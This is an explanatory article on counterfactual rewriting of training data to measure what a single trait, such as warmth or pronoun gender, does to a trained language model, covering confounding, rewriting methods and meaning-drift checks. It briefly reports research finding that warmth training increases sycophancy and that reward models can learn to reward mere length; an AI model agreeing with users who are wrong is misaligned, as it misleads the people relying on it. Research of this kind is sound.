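# Counterfactual Rewriting of Training Data: Isolating What a Single Trait Does to a Language Model

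## What does a counterfactual rewrite of training data test?

Counterfactual rewriting of training data tests what one property of text does to a language model that learns from it. The experimenter rewrites a body of text so that the property changes while the meaning stays the same, trains one model on the original and another on the rewrite, and compares how the two behave. The property can be almost anything about wording, such as the warmth of a chatbot's replies or the gender of the pronouns in web documents. The word "counterfactual" comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened if one thing had been different.

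### Corpora, training and seeds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a training procedure adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text it learns from is called its corpus. Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model massive amounts of varied data to give it a broad base of information (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as examples of how a helpful assistant replies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The models then trained on another 100 billion tokens, selected to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, before the main fine-tuning began. An experimenter can rewrite text for either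 stage, but rewriting trillions of tokens takes far more work than rewriting a few thousand chatbot replies.

Training also involves chance, because the parameters start from random values and the documents arrive in a shuffled order. A random seed is the number that fixes these draws, so a new seed gives a somewhat different model from the same corpus. The size of the difference depends on what is measured. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small models of five sizes with nine new seeds each. Average accuracy mostly held steady across seeds, but two models that differed only in their seed agreed moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports larger swings in benchmark scores for models of 1.3 billion parameters, even when only the starting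 values varied. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying either the starting values or the data order alone produced nearly as much spread as varying both.

Fixing the seed does not remove all variation between training runs. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated a stretch of pretraining from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and still got different results. They attributed this to noise from spreading the computation over many processors. A difference between just two models may therefore be due to chance.

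### Why sorting existing text is not enough

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether polite training text makes a model more or less accurate. Training one model on the polite answers from a question-and-answer site and another on the curt ones, then comparing their scores on the same test, would reveal very little about politeness, because the two sets of answers may differ in other ways. *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof et al., 2013) found that on Stack Exchange, a network of such sites, users with the highest reputations were less polite than those with the lowest. If reputation goes with expertise, the curt set contains better answers, and the model trained on it may score higher for that reason. The sets could also differ in topic, if people are more polite about parenting than about compiler errors.

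Other studies of text face the same difficulty. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, asked whether polite complaints get faster replies, and noted that politeness typically goes along with other properties, such as topic, brevity and sentiment, that also affect the outcome. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset whose negative texts also have more typos. Comparing its negative and positive texts measures the effect of the typos as well as the sentiment. Collecting more data does not help, because the new negative texts will also have more typos. Researchers can adjust statistically for such confounding factors, but only for those they can measure in the data. With rewriting, the experimenter makes a curt version of a polite text instead of searching for a curt text that happens to match it in everything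 else.

The *target trait* is the one property of the text that the experimenter tries to change. The *content* is the assertions, advice and questions in a text, as distinct from their wording. The *rewriter* is whatever produces the altered text. It can be a rule that swaps "he" for "she", a person or, most often now, another language model. A *counterfactual pair* is two versions of a text that are meant to differ only in the target trait. They usually differ in other ways too, such as length, grammar or formatting, and each of these extra differences is an *off-target change*. An *arm* of the experiment, as in a clinical trial, is one version of the corpus together with the model or models trained on it.

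### The effect and its parts

The quantity that a rewriting experiment estimates is

Δ = Eₛ[B(M(D₁, s))] − Eₛ[B(M(D₀, s))]

Here D₀ is the original corpus and D₁ is the rewritten one. M(D, s) is the model produced by training on corpus D with random seed s. The rest of the training recipe, such as the starting model, number of training steps and learning rate, is the same for both corpora. B is the behaviour of interest, measured as a number, such as the percentage of exam questions the model gets wrong. Eₛ is the average over seeds, and Δ is the difference between the two corpora's averages.

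Averaging over runs matters because even a corpus of a million counterfactual pairs, used for one training run in each arm, yields only one observation of Δ. The unit that responds to the treatment is the trained model, not the text. Suppose B varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. This variation alone gives the difference between arms a standard deviation of about 2.8 points with one independent run per arm, and about 1.3 points with five. Nadkarni and colleagues used three to five runs per condition, and kept the compute manageable by retraining short stretches of pretraining.

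A nonzero Δ does not make the trait the only cause of the behaviour, or even the main one. It does not establish that the trait caused the difference at all, since D₁ differs from D₀ in more than the trait. To separate the possibilities, write b(t, o, r) for the expected behaviour of a model trained on a corpus where the target trait (t), the off-target changes (o) and the imprint of the rewriter (r) are each set either to 0, as in the original, or to 1, as in the rewrite. Then

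Δ = b(1,1,1) − b(0,0,0) = τ + ω + ρ + ι

- τ = b(1,0,0) − b(0,0,0) is the effect of the trait alone.
- ω = b(0,1,0) − b(0,0,0) is the effect of the off-target changes alone.
- ρ = b(0,0,1) − b(0,0,0) is the effect of the rewriter's imprint alone.
- ι is the remainder, the interactions: whatever the components do together beyond the sum of what each does separately.

The imprint is technically an off-target change, but it has its own symbol because a language model may carry its habits of phrasing into every text it rewrites, including patterns that a checklist of visible properties would miss. In this formula, ω covers the visible changes and ρ covers the rest.

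An invented example shows why the last term, ι, matters. A model trained on the original corpus gets 20% of questions wrong. Making the answers warmer, with nothing else changed, would raise this to 23%, so τ is 3 points. Making them only longer would lower it to 19%, so ω is −1 point. The imprint has no effect. But the model trained on the actual rewrites, which are both warmer and longer, gets 26% wrong, so Δ is 6 points and ι is the remaining 4. An experimenter who reported Δ as the effect of warmth would report twice the true effect. Subtracting a separately measured effect of length would make the estimate worse, raising it to 7 points.

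The simplest experiment observes only two of the eight possible settings of b, which gives one equation for four unknowns. Adding arms can help separate them. For example, if the same rewriter produces both D₁ and D₀, its imprint is in both corpora and ρ largely cancels. Assumptions can also help. Reber and colleagues estimate a trait's average treatment effect (the mean difference it makes with everything else held fixed) on the scores of a finished reward model, which is a model that grades answers. They assume that the rewriter's accidental changes add to the score independently of the trait, which amounts to setting the corresponding interactions to zero. This assumption is convenient for a grader but riskier for training, where a model can learn that two features go together.

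A deeper difficulty with τ is that nobody can write the text that b(1,0,0) describes, which is warmer and otherwise unchanged. Warmth has to be put into words, and those words have their own length, rhythm and frequency. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about edits to the questions people put to finished models, and calls every such edit a compound treatment. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, but paraphrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, so the first figure alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender. An experiment can only estimate an average effect over the particular ways in which the rewriter expressed the trait.

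### One answer in three versions

For example, a user might ask whether cooked rice left on the counter overnight is safe to eat after reheating. Here are three versions of the same answer.

- Plain: "No. Cooked rice left out overnight can contain a toxin made by the bacterium Bacillus cereus, and reheating does not destroy it. Throw the rice away."
- Warm: "Ugh, I know how annoying it is to waste good food! Sadly, it isn't safe: cooked rice left out overnight can contain a toxin made by the bacterium Bacillus cereus, and reheating won't destroy it. Let's throw this batch away."
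- Cold: "No. Cooked rice left out overnight can contain a toxin made by Bacillus cereus. Reheating does not destroy it. Discard the rice."

| | Plain | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Reason | Toxin survives reheating | Same | Same |
| Advice | Throw it away | Same | Same |
| Remark about the user's feelings | No | Yes | No |
| Mention that Bacillus cereus is a bacterium | Yes | Yes | No |
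| Place of the verdict | First word | Second sentence | First word |
| Length in words | 26 | 40 | 22 |
| Contractions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top three rows show what the experimenter wanted to preserve, and the rewrites preserve it. In the lower rows, the cold version has lost a small piece of information, which is *content drift*, an off-target change that alters what the text says. The warm version has gained an assertion about how annoying it is to waste food, and it is debatable whether that is content or just part of what makes the text warm.

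Whether the other rows count as off-target depends on how the experimenter defined the trait. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) counts informal language as part of warmth, along with empathy, validation and inclusive pronouns, so under that definition the contractions and the "let's" are part of the treatment. Its cold style is direct, concise and emotionally neutral, so comparing warm with cold is, by design, partly a comparison of long with short. A narrower definition, such as "expresses sympathy", would make both length and contractions off-target.

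The warm answer also delays its verdict, which is easy to overlook. A language model writes from left to right, so fine-tuning on thousands of answers like this one trains it to produce a sympathetic sentence before giving a yes or no. If the model later agrees with users too readily, either the sympathy or the delay might be responsible. To help tell which, a careful experimenter might also train on a second warm version that begins "No, sadly" and puts the sympathy at the end.

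### Rewriting the question and rewriting the training text

Much of the research that uses the word "counterfactual" involves a cheaper experiment, in which the researcher rewrites the input to a model that is already trained. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) put 570 multiple-choice questions to four commercial models, all since superseded, in seven tones ranging from flattery to threats. The gap between the best and worst tones was 1.3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 12.5 for the smaller Flash Lite. Threats gave Gemini 2.5 Flash its best score and ChatGPT-5-nano its worst. These results show how particular models respond to tone in a question, but not how tone in the training text affected those models. Training on rude answers could have made a model less accurate even if rude questions have no effect on it.

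A test-time experiment compares one model's responses to two inputs, so each observation takes two queries. A training-time experiment compares two groups of models on the same test, and each observation requires a training run. The model also learns to produce text like the rewritten text during training, rather than reacting to it as it would at test time.

Both kinds of pair can appear in one study. Nadkarni and colleagues started from early saved states of the OLMo 2 models. They took the documents that came next in pretraining and mentioned professions on which the models showed gender bias, changed the gender of the pronouns, and retrained the models. The bias shrank, as measured by a test made of sentence pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. The treatment is the change to the training documents, and the test pairs are used only to measure its effect. Ibrahim and colleagues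 tried to make models warmer both by fine-tuning them and by instructing unmodified models to be warmer, and the instructions had smaller and less consistent effects.

### Filtering, adding and reweighting

Developers routinely filter documents out of training corpora, such as duplicates or harmful material, and add new ones. They also reweight documents so that the model trains on some more often than others, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they gave extra weight to high-quality text in the pretraining of Olmo 3. These operations change which documents the model trains on and how often, whereas a rewrite keeps the same set of documents and changes the wording inside them.

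Rewriting has a large advantage over filtering for studying what a trait does. A filter that deletes every curt answer from the question-and-answer site also deletes the experts' answers, so curtness is still confounded with expertise. Nadkarni and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Removing large sets of documents is more likely to alter behaviour but also shifts word frequencies and subject matter, while editing single words is more precise but may be too small a change to have any effect. Filtering does have the advantage of leaving the remaining documents in their original wording, free of any rewriter's imprint.

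## How is the rewritten corpus made?

Experimenters have produced rewritten text with four methods, which appeared in roughly this order: rules that swap words, paid human editors, models trained specially to rewrite, and general-purpose language models prompted with an instruction. The first three all date from before 2025, and most new work uses prompting. The older methods' failures are still worth knowing because a prompted model can fail in the same ways less visibly.

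### Word-swap rules

The simplest way to rewrite a corpus is to swap words using a list of pairs, such as "he" and "she". *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to weaken the link that language systems make between occupations and gender. Its method, counterfactual data augmentation, copies each training text, swaps the gendered words in the copy, and trains the model on both versions. For example, "The doctor ran because he is late" is copied as "The doctor ran because she is late".

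A one-to-one list of word swaps can't handle "her", which corresponds to both "him" and "his". "I saw her" should become "I saw him", but "I saw her dog" should become "I saw his dog". Always choosing "him" would produce "I saw him dog". Changing these sentences from male to female causes no such error, because "him" and "his" both become "her". The errors are therefore concentrated in texts changed from female to male, and a model trained on them could learn that sentences about men are more often ungrammatical. Lu and colleagues fixed this by using part-of-speech tags to tell whether each "her" is an object or a possessive. They also left gendered words unchanged when the words referred to a named person, to avoid turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth".

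They tested the repaired rule on a program that works out which words in a text refer to the same person. The program's average bias across occupations fell by 66%, with no loss of accuracy. In a small language model, bias fell by 46% with the repaired rule and by 85% with the crude one. The crude rule has an advantage on this measure because it mirrors every gendered sentence, even where the result is nonsense, while the repaired rule leaves some of the original imbalance. A good score on the target behaviour therefore doesn't show that the rewritten text still makes sense.

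Even a swap that leaves the sentence grammatical can change more than gender. The list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster", "tutors" with "governesses" and "governor" with "matron", so "The governor signed the bill" becomes "The matron signed the bill", which also changes the person's job.

Later work extended the rules to names and to other languages. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) describes how Hall Maudslay and colleagues added name swaps, using US Social Security data to decide which names go with which gender. In Spanish or Hebrew, changing a word's gender also means changing other words in the sentence to agree, so a method by Zmigrod and colleagues, described in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), re-inflects whole sentences. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020)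 instead swaps the gendered words in the English sentence and uses a translation model to produce the foreign one. This avoids writing rules for each language, but the translation model's own tendencies then enter the corpus. Researchers are still refining the approach, for instance in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026).

### Human editors

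In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) hired people to rewrite film reviews, because no word list can turn a negative review into a positive one. They found the workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They dropped the longest 20% of a set of reviews, sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative, and sent each to two workers. The workers had to reverse the verdict, keep the review coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

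The researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%. For 60 reviews neither revision was acceptable, which left 2,440 pairs. A second set used sentence pairs from natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Workers edited one sentence of each pair, once for each of the two other answers, and other workers checked the results. The whole project cost $10,778.14, at 65 cents per revision.

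Two people told to make minimal changes to the same text may change different parts of it. In a study by Kaushik and colleagues, the places where two workers edited the same review overlapped by 25.5%, and the overlap was lower for long reviews than for short ones. Human editing can also leave a detectable imprint. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned to tell the original reviews from the revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

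Swapping "he" for "she" leaves the correct answer to the task unchanged, but the edits to these film reviews reverse it. To teach models which words matter, editors changed each review's verdict and tried to preserve everything else, such as the genre and the plot. In ordinary reviews, "horror" appears more often with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. Editors had no reason to change either word, so in the combined set each appears equally often with both verdicts and is no longer a useful clue. BERT trained on 3,400 original and revised reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% for BERT trained on 3,400 originals.

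Another study found little of this benefit. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 original and edited inference examples, and separately on 8,300 ordinary ones. Training on the edited set gave no advantage on a test with more varied sources of text. It gave worse results on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every sentence, a phrase that doesn't change the logic but can lead a model to answer "contradiction". The edited set also contained only about 70% as many distinct short word sequences as the ordinary set, since each edit repeats most of its source. Huang and colleagues argued that if an edit takes as long as writing a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits as training data.

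Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation, which a little arithmetic makes clear. Let y be the correct label, +1 or −1, and let x be a feature that an editor leaves alone. Suppose that in the original texts x·y averages μ, so x helps to predict the label. The edit flips the label and leaves x as it was, so in the edited texts the average is −μ. Over both sets together it is

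½μ + ½(−μ) = 0

and a linear model trained on both gives x no weight. This is welcome if x is the word "horror". But the same cancellation happens to any genuine clue that the editors did not happen to edit. In one example, an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to produce a contradiction, and the model learns to look only at verbs. It then misses the contradiction when someone changes "two children" to "three children". In their simplified setting, where genuine and misleading clues start out equally strong, editing does more harm than good if the edited clues carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

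Results with RoBERTa were consistent with this. After training on edits that only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. After training on the same number of ordinary examples, it scored 69.3% on the negation edits. Training sets with more types of edit gave better results on unfamiliar text.

The critics were asking whether edited data make better models. Edited data that fail at this may still be useful for measuring what a trait does, but the critics' explanation points to a risk for measurement too. If every warm reply opens with "I totally understand", the experiment may test little more than that phrase, so the rewriter needs instructions to vary how it expresses the trait.

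### Trained rewriting models

Paying people to rewrite every text is impractical for a large corpus. Experimenters can instead collect several thousand human rewrites and fine-tune a model to imitate them. The model receives a source text and a code for the desired change, and learns to produce the edited version. The rewriter trained on PANDA, a collection of human rewrites that change demographic terms, is one model-based alternative to word lists, and *FairFlow* (2024) is another. Such a model can use context to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his", without a separate rule. Experimenters can also keep the model's parameters fixed so that others can reproduce the corpus.

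The drawbacks are that each new trait needs its own training pairs, and that the model copies whatever habits those pairs contain. The experimenter must also decide how freely the model should rewrite. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) went beyond minimal edits to get richer training data, but the more freely a model rewrites, the more it may change besides the trait the experimenter wants to isolate.

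### Prompted language models

A prompted model needs no training pairs, and its instructions can be short. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) wanted varied examples of safe replies to harmful requests, so they had the open model Qwen3-8B rewrite its own replies in ten styles, including playful, poetic and technical. In the instructions, they named the style and forbade introductions and comments about the rewriting, but they set no limit on changes to meaning or length. This was adequate for making the dataset more diverse, but it would not be for finding out what a playful style does to a model.

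An experiment on a single trait needs a longer procedure, which begins with drawing a random sample of the corpus before any rewriting. Choosing only texts that look easy to rewrite would limit the result to texts of that kind. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, dropped the longest reviews, which limited their result to shorter ones. If the corpus consists of questions and replies, the experimenter usually rewrites only the replies, so that the questions are the same in every arm.

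The next step is the instruction, which defines the trait and then forbids specific side changes by name. "Change nothing else" is too vague, because a model may not regard a new bulleted list as a change. An instruction for the warmth example might read:

"Rewrite this reply so that it sounds warmer. Keep every fact, number, recommendation and expression of doubt. If the reply begins with yes or no, keep that word in the first sentence. Do not add headings, lists, emoji or questions. Stay within 10% of the original length."

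Ibrahim and colleagues also used prompts to produce their warm replies. A well-designed experiment gives the same rewriting model a parallel instruction for each of the other arms. One of these arms can be a *placebo rewrite*, in which the model is told to rephrase the text without changing the target trait.

Experimenters then filter the rewrites. Simple programs can catch refusals, missing numbers, altered code and leftover remarks such as "Here is the warmer version". A classifier or a human reader can check that the trait changed. Checking the meaning is harder, and experimenters often use a *fidelity judge*, a language model that scores whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of its source.

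If a rewrite fails in one arm, the experimenter should remove that item from every arm. If the rewriter often refuses to make medical replies colder, for example, dropping only the failures would leave the cold arm with less medical text than the warm arm, and that alone could cause a difference in medical accuracy. Kaushik and colleagues followed this rule for their inference examples, keeping an item only if it had a valid edit of every kind, and lost about 9% of the data. The loss grows with the number of arms. If 95% of rewrites succeed in each of three arms, independently, about 8,570 of 10,000 replies remain. These replies are also easier to rewrite than average, so the result may not apply to the whole corpus.

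The last step is to match each rewrite's length to its source's, because longer replies give a model more tokens to learn from and teach it to write longer replies. Cutting the end off a long rewrite would remove content, so it is better to generate several candidates for each source, choose the one closest in length, and drop the item from every arm if none is close enough.

Length matching can weaken the trait. The plain answer about leftover rice has 26 words and the warm one has 40. The warm answer can be shortened to 26 words: "Sadly, no. Cooked rice left out overnight can contain a toxin made by the bacterium Bacillus cereus, and reheating won't destroy it. Let's throw it away." But this version omits the remark about the user's feelings, which provided most of the warmth. The experimenter can use the warmer rewrites and accept that they also differ in length, use the less warm rewrites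 that match in length, or run both.

### Replacing the text or adding to it

The experimenter can replace the originals with the rewrites or keep both in the corpus. Replacement creates the separate experimental arms needed to estimate the trait's effect. Keeping both versions, often with the same correct answer, teaches the model that the trait should make no difference. Lu and colleagues added their swapped copies to the originals because they wanted a model that ignored gender.

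Adding the rewrites to the original corpus also makes it larger. Comparing it with the original then mixes the effect of the rewrites with the effect of more training data, so a fair control needs as many examples as the enlarged corpus. Kaushik and colleagues and their critics both included such controls.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds rewritten answers to the training data for reward models. The aim is to have these models reward accuracy and relevance, regardless of length or formatting. A language model first listed the qualities that ought to decide which of two answers is better (the "causal rubrics"). It then rewrote existing answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time. Each rewrite was paired with its original in the training data, with a label showing which was better.

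These rewrites have off-target changes like any others. A clearer version of an answer may also be longer, and the grader could learn to reward the length. To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues took the same two answers, placed them under an unrelated question and labelled them a tie. A reward model gives each answer a score s, and the probability that it prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

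For an ordinary pair, training pushes P towards 1 for the better answer. For a tie, it pushes P towards 0.5, which requires equal scores. Neither answer helps with the unrelated question, so the grader learns that extra length alone should not raise the score. This works without anyone knowing in advance which off-target changes the rewriter made.

The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether graders pick the better answer, by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on safety questions by 13.2%. This is good evidence that the added pairs make a better grader, but it doesn't show how much each quality contributed, because the researchers trained the grader on the rewrites for all of them together. They also kept only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranked wrongly or with low confidence. This selection is an efficient way to improve a grader, but estimating an average effect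 would require an unselected sample.

### Which examples to rewrite

An experimenter who cannot afford to rewrite everything has to choose. Nadkarni and colleagues picked documents that mentioned particular professions. In September 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested a more general way of choosing, based on influence functions. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example z it is

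I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, f is a measure of the behaviour, and L(z, θ) is the model's error on the example z. The gradients ∇f and ∇L are the directions in parameter space that raise f and L fastest. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around θ, and its inverse converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move if the example had more weight. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

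The behaviour was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence, separately for each of four open models. They selected 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They called the top group "helpful" and the bottom group "harmful", referring only to the predicted effect on abstention. One "harmful" example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the original reply speculated instead of admitting ignorance.

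They then changed the selected examples in one of four ways and retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, replaced each reply with one of 80 stock refusals, or replaced each reply with one of 20 stock statements of willingness to help. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after retraining with the stock refusals.

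| Model | No rewriting | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The comparison with random examples matters most because both conditions put the same number of refusals into the corpus. Rewriting the selected examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in all eight cases, though in one (the "harmful" group for Gemma3-4B) the margin was under 2 points. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting more examples generally produced a larger change, but deleting more did not. Rewriting also reduced precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, in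 all four models. In OLMo2-1B, precision fell from 66% to 62% when the "harmful" examples were rewritten.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, showed the same contrast. OLMo2-7B scored 84% on a standard safety test before any change. Replacing the replies in the "helpful" group with statements of willingness cut the score to 42%, while deleting the group left it at 83%. Filtering out examples can therefore make them look unimportant even when rewriting their replies would change the model a great deal.

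The treatment in these rewrites is the content, so they do not isolate a style. A stock refusal that replaces a paragraph about music differs from it in almost every respect, including what it asserts and how long it is. Luo and colleagues note that their method suits behaviours with an obvious opposite, such as answering and refusing.

An experimenter could still use influence scores to choose which replies to make warmer. If the scores worked as well for tone, rewriting a small number of replies might produce a measurable effect. But the estimate would probably overstate the effect of making an average reply warmer, because it would come from the replies most likely to matter. To estimate the average effect, the experimenter needs to rewrite the whole corpus or a random part of it.

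## How well do rewrites keep the meaning, and how is drift detected?

A rewriter asked for a kinder tone might turn "This is wrong" into "This may not be quite right". Whether this is content drift depends on what counts as the same content. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives a common definition of paraphrases as two texts that have the same meaning but can differ in words and structure, which leaves open how to tell whether two meanings are the same.

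### Four standards for "the same content"

The loosest standard is that both versions contain the same facts. Both sentences describe a problem with the same thing, so they meet this standard if we ignore the hedging.

A stricter standard is mutual entailment, which requires the original and the rewrite to entail each other. According to *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009), a text entails a statement if a person who reads and trusts the text would infer that the statement is most likely true. Someone who trusts "This is wrong" can infer that it may not be quite right, but someone told only that it may not be quite right can't infer that it is wrong. The test also catches smaller changes, such as replacing "car" with "vehicle". In an example from *LGMT* (2026), "My car has four wheels" entails "I own a car", but "My vehicle has four wheels" does not, because the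 vehicle could be a quad bike.

People do not require paraphrases to entail each other. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) describes a corpus in which annotators found entailment in both directions for only 64% of the pairs they considered paraphrases. Entailment held in one direction for 28% and in neither for 8%. One pair without entailment differed in whether someone gets a thing or has a higher chance of getting it.

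A third standard is that both versions express the same degree of confidence. That pair would fail it too, and so would "This is wrong" and "This may not be quite right". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats expressed certainty as separate from factual accuracy, since a rewrite can keep a claim and still change how certain the writer sounds.

The fourth standard is that both versions imply the same advice. A student told that an answer is wrong will redo it, but one told that it may not be quite right might leave it alone. If the teacher is known to be tactful, though, both sentences mean "do it again". Entailment is of little use here, because an instruction such as "Throw the rice away" is neither true nor false. A rewriter could keep every statement about the toxin in the rice but replace the instruction with "it's your call".

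The standard an experiment needs depends on the outcome it measures. Softer corrections in the training text probably do little harm if the outcome is skill at arithmetic, but they directly train the behaviour being measured if the outcome is whether the model agrees with users who are wrong. In the second case, the experimenter has to decide before any rewriting whether a drop in confidence is part of warmth or is content drift, because no detection method can settle that afterwards.

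### Comparing words and vectors

The oldest automatic measures count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in one text also appear in the other. It takes little compute and catches rewrites that have almost nothing in common with the original. But it can miss a change from "Reheating does not destroy the toxin" to "Reheating does destroy the toxin", which reverses the meaning but leaves every other word the same. It also gives a low score to a good rewrite in a very different tone, because the wording differs.

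Embedding similarity is less literal. A model turns each text into a vector (a long list of numbers), and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Embedding models give similar vectors to texts that say the same thing in different words, so comparing the vectors gives a measure of shared meaning. BERTScore compares single tokens instead. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. Both methods account for synonyms, but neither separates differences in style from differences in content. Changing one number in a long reply moves the score very little, while a large change of tone can move it a lot.

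One remedy is to hide the style words before comparing the original with the rewrite. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) found that this brought the best of its measures somewhat closer to human ratings on average. This method requires a list of the style words, which is feasible to make for profanity but harder for warmth.

### Checking what follows from what

Running an entailment model (a classifier trained for natural language inference) in both directions gives more information than a similarity score. The rewriter has added something if the rewrite does not follow from the source, and has left something out if the source does not follow from the rewrite. However, a warm remark such as "I know how annoying it is to waste good food" never follows from the plain answer, so a strict two-way test would reject most successful warm rewrites unless the experimenter removes such remarks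 first.

Models of this kind can also give high scores to rewrites that change how confident a text sounds. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes rewrites of scientific papers that deliberately made them sound more or less confident, and others that changed how fluent the English was. AlignScore, a model that rates how well one text supports another, scored the rewrites between 0.895 and 0.982 out of 1. Much of the text was unchanged, with 57% to 80% of the matched sentences identical to the originals. Even so, an experimenter who saw only these scores could not tell that some rewrites were hedged and others were not.

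Question answering is a more targeted check. A model writes questions about the source, answers them from each version, and compares the answers. *When Less is More* (2026), on compressing text and reconstructing it, gives instructions for writing questions that expose drift. The answers should come out wrong if the new version swaps who did what to whom, replaces a specific name with a general category, drops an item from a list, or weakens a link between cause and effect. The correct answer must be an exact string from the original, which makes scoring easy but would penalise a restyled text for harmless changes of wording. Question answering also misses anything that no question covers, including claims added in the new version if the questions are written from the source alone.

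In claim extraction, a model splits one version of a text into short statements and checks each against the other version. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) uses one such tool, FActScore, to check whether the original news article supports the claims in its rewrite. This catches invented and distorted claims. To catch omissions, the experimenter must also check whether the original's claims appear in the rewrite. This method can also miss changes in hedging. If the extractor records both "X causes Y" and "X may cause Y" as "X causes Y", the comparison won't detect the difference.

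### Counting what should have stayed constant

Experimenters can also measure particular off-target traits in each version and compare the averages. Counts are enough for length, hedges and pronouns, while sentiment and formality need a classifier. The averages reveal tendencies that a single pair can't show. One missing "probably" may be an accident, but if a third of them disappear across the corpus, the rewriter tends to remove them. This method can't detect an isolated error, such as a wrong dose in one reply, and it covers only the traits that experimenters choose to measure.

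Counting specific phrases can also help filter out bad rewrites as they are produced. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed longer versions of scientific claims that did not claim any more. Their rewriter kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which asserts something new. For 67% of 46 items in the first batch, most annotators judged that the meaning had shifted. Three revisions of the prompt did not stop the padding. A program that rejected any rewrite containing a phrase from a fixed list brought the 67% down to 11%.

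### Agreement with human raters

Researchers usually validate these measures by correlating them with human ratings of how well a rewrite keeps the content. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) reported a correlation of 0.57 for an embedding measure on 200 pairs, which looked encouraging. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) found that measures based on trained models agreed with human ratings more closely than word overlap did, but agreement fell when the comparison included only the best rewriting systems. The measures may therefore be less reliable for current work, where almost every rewrite is fluent and the errors are small.

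The clearest test so far is *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* by Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025). They suspected that similarity measures did well on existing datasets only because the bad rewrites there also happened to look unlike their sources. They therefore built a test set of 500 rewrites, with two for each source. One changed the style a great deal but kept the content, and the other stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. For the source "President of China lunches with Brazilian President", the good rewrite used a more positive style and described great presidents strengthening ties over lunch. The faulty one had the Chinese president enjoying lunches with the Brazilian first lady.

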